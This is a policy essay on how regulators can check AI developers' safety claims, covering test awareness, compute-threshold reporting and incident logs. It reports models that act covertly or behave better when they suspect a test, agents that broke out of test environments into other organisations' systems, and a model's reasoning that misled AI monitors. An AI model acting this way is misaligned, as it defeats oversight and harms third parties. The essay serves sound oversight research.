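Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Gemini and the human judges both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools than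 on ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because the most serious alignment tests involve such tasks.

The models in that study were answering a direct question, and a model that can spot a test when asked might never think about it otherwise. But some models raise the subject unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

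OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. They trained models to reason about principles against such conduct before acting, then tested them in a wide range of unfamiliar situations. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

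The models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. The training probably helped, but part of the fall in covert behaviour may have come from models getting better at noticing tests. The 0.4 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use.

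All these experiments used models from 2025, and more capable models may well be better at spotting tests. The *Summary* from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart worked, is an informal version of their report. It says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

A good result on an alignment test therefore has at least two explanations. The model may behave well in general, or it may do so only when it has reason to suspect a test. Repeating the test will not show which is correct, even if an independent examiner runs it. California's own laboratory passed the Volkswagens for much the same reason. More realistic tests and monitoring of models in actual use should help, although monitoring can begin only after a company has released a model or started using it internally.

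Bad results are more reliable than good ones. If a model deceives its testers despite signs that it is in a test, they have little reason to expect it to behave better elsewhere, unless it treated an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and played the villain. Even with that exception, GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is easier to interpret than a pass would have been.

### The case for letting developers test

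Developers have good reasons for doing most of this work themselves. They have the model months before anyone else, including early checkpoints and versions without safeguards, and they can read internal records they would not show a competitor. They can also stop a model before their own staff use it. An outside body that tested only released products would not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not released.

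A regulator that needed three months to design and run its tests would often report on a model that customers had already stopped using. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within one month and had planned another launch for the next. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

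Singer and colleagues accept that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Their own team's career moves illustrate how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California agency that receives the companies' reports. Governments can recruit good testers, and Britain's AI Security Institute has done so by hiring from the leading companies, but they have to compete with those companies on pay.

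These are strong arguments for having developers run tests, but weaker arguments for believing the results. Access and expertise help a company find problems and also help it design tests that its model will pass. Scher and Thiergart think that unverified self-reported evaluations provide very little confidence on their own. They want assurance that testers have the right model, a process that is secure for both sides, and tests that measure what matters. They regard the last as unsolved even if the other two work, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

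Jackson praises OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. That objection would stand even if OpenAI's tests were excellent, because a company that can shelve a model on its own authority can also release one.

Scher and Thiergart may be too pessimistic about ordinary regulation, since they were writing about rival governments with large budgets and strong motives to cheat. MIRI acknowledges that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws. A company's employees can also talk to the authorities, and SB 53 bars it from punishing the staff responsible for safety for doing so. But Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though it was an ordinary company facing ordinary regulators.

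## Reports of training compute

Testers need a finished model, or at least a saved copy of one, before they can measure its abilities. Governments that want earlier warning have asked developers to report training compute, which can be calculated in advance. This figure looks more objective than a test score because it comes from multiplication and doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to bring out the model's abilities, but the developer still supplies all the numbers being multiplied.

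### Why laws count operations

Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and compute is easier to define than capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it was not feasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters (the weights) and the amount of training data. The number of parameters alone can be misleading. Among eight small models the Commission examined, one with 1 billion parameters had used nearly nine times as much compute as one with 3.8 billion.

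Reports of training compute can also give regulators early notice. A large training run takes months of planning, and the company has to reserve the chips before it starts, so it can tell a regulator that a very large model is coming before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

### The American rule, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the largest models. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them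 do harm.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, fast enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports and asked questions if a company reported a very large cluster but no large model. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report certain large training runs by foreign customers. Those reports would have come from the owner of the machines instead of the developer.

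The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024) under which companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. These confirmations would have been useful because a company that hid a run would have had to make a false statement instead of staying silent.

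The proposed rule described notices, questions and answers. It did not describe inspections, although the law behind it allowed the government to inspect a company's records and premises. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53 also uses the figure of 10²⁶.

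### The European duty to notify

The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above it is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole European market or society. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

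*Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer estimates total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks start then. If it is lower, the developer tracks actual use in case the total later crosses the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer reached it.

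Developers may choose their own method, but the guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

*C = N × L × H × U*

*C* is training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* the utilisation, which is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The other method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For some large language models it comes down to this approximation:

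*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the short pieces of text into which developers divide training data. For each parameter and token, running the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. Commerce's proposed rule had to specify that a combined multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, because a company that counted it as one would have halved its total.

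The guidelines also set out what belongs in the total:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All operations that directly update the model's weights | Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic (machine-made) training data, including data later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into this one | Training a larger model that this one learned from by distillation |
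| Fine-tuning (further training) before release | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Leaving the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total simplifies the count, but can hide an enormous amount of compute that the smaller model benefits from.

The estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less exact. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ does not have to notify, yet the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. Developers must keep monitoring as the run proceeds, which should catch some of these cases.

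A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to provide the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, if it learns that the model exists.

### How the EU enforces the rule now

The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler wrote that the Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers whose models met them received extra questions.

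The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later, but the delay did not directly affect its powers over general-purpose models. Staffing still limits enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people. According to Lawfare, the research group Pour Demain recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

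The Office's power to test models is of limited use for checking training compute. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that rules adopted in July 2026 let the Office's evaluators access a model through an API, a connection that lets other software use it. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's behaviour that way, but not how many operations went into training it. To find that out, they would need the company's records or information from someone who had worked on the training run. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. An engineer who saw the real chip allocation could use it to give the Office evidence that the company had not chosen to provide.

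### Checking the arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published unusually full details of its training, so anyone can try both of the Commission's methods on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a model with 405 billion parameters and a dense design, in which every token passes through the whole network. The simple formula suits dense models, but it would overstate the compute for designs in which each token uses only part of the network, because it multiplies by the total number of parameters.

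Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

*6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations*

This matches the total that Meta itself reported. It is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of work by H100 chips. That is equivalent to running 16,384 chips, the number Meta used in the main phase, for about 78 days. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, puts its peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. If the chips had run at peak speed throughout, they would have performed:

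*(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations*

This is almost three times the first estimate. Chips never run at peak speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35 per cent of peak speed.

That figure is plausible. Meta reported utilisation of about 40 per cent in the main phase of training, which would raise the hardware estimate to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The difference of about 16 per cent is within the Commission's margin. Some of the chip-hours probably went on work that the simple formula omits, such as repeating steps after a failure.

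If the methods had agreed only at a utilisation of 5 or 95 per cent, readers would have had good reason to ask Meta what was wrong. But a large error can still produce a plausible utilisation. NVIDIA lists a peak for the H100 that is about twice as high in an 8-bit format. Someone who used that figure by mistake would get a utilisation of about 17 per cent, and might attribute it to inefficient software.

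The larger weakness is that Meta supplied the inputs to both calculations. Outsiders can count the parameters because Meta published the weights, but they cannot count the tokens or the chip-hours. A developer that wanted to report half its true compute could halve both figures, and the implied utilisation would still be 35 per cent. The agreement between the calculations shows that Meta's figures are consistent with one another, which would expose a careless mistake or a clumsy lie, but not false figures chosen to match.

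There is no sign that Meta did this, and it had little reason to, because the model was so far from either threshold that a modest change would not have moved it across.

### Estimates from outside

Many developers publish much less than Meta did. The best-known outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. Where a company discloses the number of parameters and the amount of data, Epoch can multiply them as above. Otherwise it may estimate compute from the chips used and the length of the training run, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch labels its firmest estimates "confident", meaning the true value should be within a factor of three. Estimates labelled "speculative" may be off by a factor of thirty.

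Such wide ranges are hard to avoid, because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose an outsider believes that a company trained a model on 50,000 to 100,000 H100s for 60 to 100 days, at 30 to 45 per cent of peak speed. Each range spans a factor of two or less, but the lowest values together give about 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the highest about 4 × 10²⁶, a fivefold difference. The outsider could be sure that the model was above the European threshold, but not that it was above California's.

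Outside estimates are also less independent than they look. An estimate for Llama 3.1 calculated from Meta's token count, for example, still relies on Meta's declaration. Estimates are more useful as a check when they draw on evidence that doesn't come from the developer, such as chip sales, electricity supply or satellite images of data centers. However, this evidence is better for estimating how much computing a company could have done than how much it used to train one model.

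These estimates are still accurate enough to help officials decide where to look. When the Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that its threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, it cited Epoch's tracking of large models. If a company has filed no notification but every reasonable estimate puts its model at several times the threshold, a regulator has grounds to ask for its records.

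### Declared and undeclared compute

Even a perfect check of Llama's figures would leave open whether Meta had trained another large model that it never mentioned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their analysis around this distinction. (The lead researcher is the Baker who drew lessons from nuclear arms control in 2023.) They are concerned with agreements between states and with uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and they divide the verification of such uses into four tasks:

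- For *declared* uses, check that models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
- For *declared* uses, check that the models, data and code have the required properties, for example by confirming test results.
- For *undeclared* uses, check that the work done in known AI data centres is fully accounted for.
- For *undeclared* uses, check that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

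The first two are about whether a declaration is correct, and the last two are about whether it is complete. A declaration can leave out a lot even when inspectors have verified everything on it, as Syria's inventory of chemical weapons shows.

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting for known data centres. In the version that relies on sensors, inspectors would estimate the total work done in a data centre from physical measurements such as its power use. They would also check the declared jobs, for instance by repeating parts of them on chips that both sides trust. The declared jobs should then add up to the estimated total.

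Suppose a data centre could have performed 100 units of work in three months. The company declares 60 units for training a model and 30 for answering customers' requests, and says the chips were otherwise idle. If the power readings show that the chips were busy almost all the time, about 10 units are unexplained. Inspectors would know that the declaration left something out, but not what the company had done with those units. The IAEA looks for missing uranium in a similar way, by comparing what should be in a plant with what is there.

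It is difficult to know how much work the chips should have done, because that depends on their utilisation. If a company says that its training software achieved 30 per cent of peak speed when it achieved 40 per cent, a quarter of the work in that period is unaccounted for. An inspector who cannot tell inefficient software from a hidden job will not detect this. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation and expected power draw for a given job and cluster as an open research problem. They also had to consider how to count operations that chips perform more than once.

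The EU's notifications would not provide the figures for a full account of a company's computing, because each covers only one model and leaves out much of the work the company's chips do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's training compute excludes safety tests, failed experiments and calculations repeated to save memory, although all of these use electricity. Even an honest company's notified totals would therefore fall well short of the computing done in its data centres.

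Accounting inside known buildings cannot reveal unknown ones. To find those, Baker and colleagues rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public information can help, although the researchers class them as less robust. The methods that depend on people are the most ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and punishes informers. The technical methods also include security features built into chips and devices that intercept the data passing between them. Many of these have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and the researchers expect that states could get around them until there is substantial progress.

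### Does compute still indicate capability?

Critics have objected to compute thresholds from the start. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, argued against them to the Commerce Department on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The general objection is that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Better training methods let a developer match last year's model with fewer operations, and distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a small one. Developers can also improve a model's answers by running it longer on each question, but training thresholds don't count that compute because it is used after training.

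A model can also exceed the threshold without having general capabilities. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the amount that normally marks a model as general-purpose. The Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it can only play chess.

The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. To correct errors in either direction, its rules let a developer contest the presumption that applies above the threshold, and let the Commission designate a model below it whose abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also change the threshold. On this view, officials use the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. It works reasonably well for that purpose, as long as they also keep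 checking models below it, for which they will receive no notification.

The reply is much weaker if anyone treats a low compute figure as evidence of safety. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about verification in general. Even if inspectors proved that a company trained its model with fewer than some number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit reduced the danger.

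The United States has meanwhile moved towards measuring capability directly. An executive order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarks of advanced hacking ability to identify the models that the government wants to see early, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme is voluntary. The benchmarks are closer to what worries officials than compute is, and they would not exclude a small but dangerous model just because it took little compute to train. But companies may assess their own models against the benchmarks, so the results can have the same weaknesses as other tests that developers run themselves. Training compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do, but testing a model badly does not change how much compute was used to train it.

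## Logs and training records given to outsiders

Test scores and compute totals briefly summarize what happened inside a company's computers. The computers also produce much longer records, such as logs, saved checkpoints, and transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a run. An outsider who can read these records depends less on the company's summary. But the company still chooses what to record, keep and hand over, and it may not know everything its records contain, as Anthropic learned in the summer of 2026.

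### Anthropic searches its transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) gives the first results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed, so the transcripts may have been the only way to find out.

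Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) corrected this account. The company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff identified them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, whereas the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

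METR's review therefore led Anthropic to find the missing set of transcripts before METR had reported anything. To prepare a collection for an outsider, a developer has to work out which transcripts belong in it and whether any are missing, which it may not do when searching for suspicious transcripts. Anthropic might have found the missing set anyway, but it had already published its results without noticing the omission.

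The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. They included all transcripts from the team that attacks Anthropic's own models, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

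### How much a clean result can show

The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that missed three in ten serious incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since Anthropic had already found each of them once.

The second stage relied on an AI model to read other models' transcripts. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one set of its AI monitors would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The reasoning written by the model under review led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The large search used a different method and did find the incident, but the example shows that text in a transcript can mislead an AI reviewer.

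People could not have done this review themselves. At one transcript a minute, a person working full time would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. Random sampling would not help much either, because the four incidents involved only seven runs. An outsider who drew 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing any of those runs. Outside reviewers of records on this scale need their own software, or they have to trust the company's.

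Even the larger search did not cover every relevant record, since a complete search of Anthropic's own archive could still miss incidents from other organisations' tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported another incident from its own testing of a Claude model, and Anthropic said it would assess those transcripts separately.

### Raw logs, extracts and summaries

A raw log is the record as the computer wrote it. An extract is a part of that record someone has selected, and a summary is someone's account of what the record contains. Companies sometimes describe sharing any of these as giving outsiders access to their data, but each allows very different checks.

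Anthropic offered outsiders three forms of evidence about its incidents. Its agreement with METR grants access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. In its July post, Anthropic promised the public one lightly redacted transcript, because releasing more could have harmed the organisations affected. Beyond that transcript, everyone except METR had to rely on Anthropic's written accounts.

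Anthropic's accounts of the three incidents changed between July and September. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had studied the transcripts more thoroughly and run further experiments, and it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The transcripts had not changed since July, but someone with only the July summary could not have tested its conclusion.

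An extract from a developer's records can be genuine but omit relevant events. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to analyse only a limited period, 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's own 37-page report also covered events before the attack and in the days after it. A reviewer limited to a few days can establish in great detail what happened in that time, but not whether the same behaviour had occurred two months earlier.

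Reviewers who receive only a summary have still less to work with. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they based their review for METR solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could look for weak arguments and missing evidence in the report but could not compare its statements with the logs.

Raw logs can be incomplete too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. From May 2025 to April 2026, this setting turned off the company's filters on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. It also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. During those months, an inspector who asked for the log of flagged conversations on these platforms would have found it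 empty, as if no contractor had asked anything dangerous. The raw transcripts still contained the conversations, but someone would have had to go back and search them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation requires complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. Repeated runs are needed to show how often a model would do the same thing, because a transcript records only what it did once.

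### What regulators receive

Regulators mostly receive summaries. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. In both states, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports under the EU Code of Practice should include more detail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

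| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and root cause |
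| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | The developer may amend its report | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

SB 53 requires "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so a California report can be as short as a few sentences. The law gives officials no power to demand the logs behind the statement. The attorney general could presumably seek them in a lawsuit, but would need a reason to bring one.

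Many alarming events also fall outside the reporting duty. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

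The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same list. Based on the published facts, Anthropic's four incidents probably met none of these definitions. The company reported no deaths or injuries and no damage near the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk, and it found no attempts to evade oversight. If so, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the public knows about the break-ins because the company chose to disclose them.

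The deadlines also depend on how well a company searches its own records. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. But neither deadline starts if no one at the company has read the evidence. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, so if the incident had been reportable, the 15 days would have started only in August.

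Both states require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical incidents, so officials could at least ask whether a company had searched its records as promised. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of California's emergency office, Cal OES.

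### Records the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep. The Commission can also request any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. This power is broad enough to cover logs and training records.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Misleading information includes accurate material that a company has arranged to give a false impression.

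The power is harder to use because requests must be specific. Officials can ask for the transcripts of a particular set of hacking tests only if they suspect that the tests took place. A request for all of a company's transcripts might bring in hundreds of millions of files, and the Commission would have to justify needing them. If it asks instead for all transcripts that show unauthorised internet access, the company has to search for them, and its answer will leave out any that the search misses. In July, Anthropic could have answered such a request honestly and still left out the January incident.

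### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors who suspect that a training record is false could, in principle, repeat some of the training. Shavit (2023) proposes this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on how governments could enforce rules on large training runs, including each other's. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The developer keeps a training transcript containing what someone would need to reproduce the training: the data, code, settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. This is different from the transcripts of model behaviour that Anthropic searched.

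Suppose the developer saved 1,001 checkpoints, which divide the training into 1,000 segments. The verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, and trains the model on the data listed for that segment. The resulting weights should match the next checkpoint, but they probably won't if the developer used other data or settings.

The verifier can re-run only a sample of the segments. If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false and the verifier re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 6 per cent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a record with many false segments than a record with only one.

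Exact matches are also hard to get. Chips round off their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. These differences build up over many steps, so the verifier has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Accepting too little would fail honest developers, while accepting too much would let some false records through.

Re-running even a small share of a large model's training takes a lot of computing. For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 1 per cent of the training would take about 13 days on 1,000 chips of the type Meta used. The verifier would also need the weights, data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Shavit wants the system to protect them, and envisages re-running the training on computers that both sides trust.

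A correct training transcript shows how a developer trained one model, but not whether the developer trained others. Baker and colleagues describe this problem as undeclared use of compute. Shavit proposes having the chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could then ask for a training transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and a snapshot that matched no transcript would point to an undeclared run. Most of the assurance that the developer had declared every run would therefore come from the chips.

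### What a signature adds

Signing a training record takes much less computation than repeating the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed records for organisations that build on models, data and software made by others. They may download a model that someone has tampered with, or one whose description belongs to a different file.

The training record covers the data and code that went into a model, the supporting software, the training settings, the type of chip, and details of the run such as its start and end times. Some items, such as the training logs, appear only as hashes. The producer signs the record, which also includes a hash of the finished model file so that nobody can pass off one model's record as another's.

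A program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate then checks the record before the organisation uses the model. It also scans the files for malicious code, and decides whether to allow the model, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies better evidence. Signed records may not always be available or reliable, and the gate relies on stricter precautions when they are missing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning a file cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but reports no results.

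The scheme is mainly designed to catch someone who interferes with a model or forges its history. A regulator also worries that the developer who signed the record may have lied in it. Suppose a developer trains a model on sixteen datasets, lists fifteen, and signs the list. The checks on the signature and the model's hash will both succeed, even ten years later. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was true or complete when the developer wrote it.

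A signature alone does not show when a developer wrote a record. The developer could write it during training or the night before an inspection, and the signature would be valid either way. To prove that it wrote the record during training, the developer would need someone else to have received the record, or at least its hash, at the time.

Signed records are still useful because, like Syria's false declaration, they commit the signer to a specific account. If a former employee later produces evidence of the sixteenth dataset, the developer cannot blame the omission on a later edit to the file. Signing also lets honest developers show that a record they hand over is the one they signed.

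### Secrecy and retention

The people most able to examine these records often cannot publish what they find. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and list important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how far they are relying on METR's word, but they cannot check the evidence themselves.

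State laws also keep much of the official evidence secret. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in California and New York. The states will publish annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are good reasons to keep the incident reports secret, since one might describe a security hole that the company has not yet fixed. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing when a company's report to the state contradicts what it told its customers.

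Any later check also depends on the company keeping the records. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, the search would have found three incidents, and the company would have had no reason to doubt that number.

SB 53 and New York's law require companies to keep the passages they black out in published documents for five years, but not the logs on which those documents are based. The EU code calls for companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, which does not help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

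Companies have legitimate reasons to delete old transcripts, which cost money to store and can contain personal information or details of security weaknesses. Keeping only the hashes would take up almost no space, but an inspector can't reconstruct a deleted log from its hash and so would have nothing to compare the hash with.

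## Hardware that attests to what was run

A developer that signs its own training records can still put false statements in them. In hardware attestation, the chip that did the work signs a report of what it ran, using a key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to access. If the protections hold, a company cannot run one program and get a signed report that names another. NVIDIA already sells data-centre chips with this feature, which it built mainly so that customers could do confidential work on machines they don't own. A regulator could use the same signatures to check an AI company.

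### From the factory to the signed report

NVIDIA's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which work in servers alongside a central processor, usually from Intel or AMD. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU and part of the central processor form a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. Anyone can ask for evidence of the environment's state before relying on it. The person or organisation that checks this evidence, called the verifier, has to trust someone at almost every step.

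1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software or to the host machine. A certificate for the matching public key identifies the chip as genuine. The verifier has to trust NVIDIA and its suppliers not to have kept or leaked a copy of the secret key.
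2. The chip measures its software. As the GPU starts, it loads only firmware (built-in, low-level software) that NVIDIA has signed, and it stores hashes of that firmware and of important settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Measuring everything in a GPU would be impractical, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA to have picked the parts that matter.
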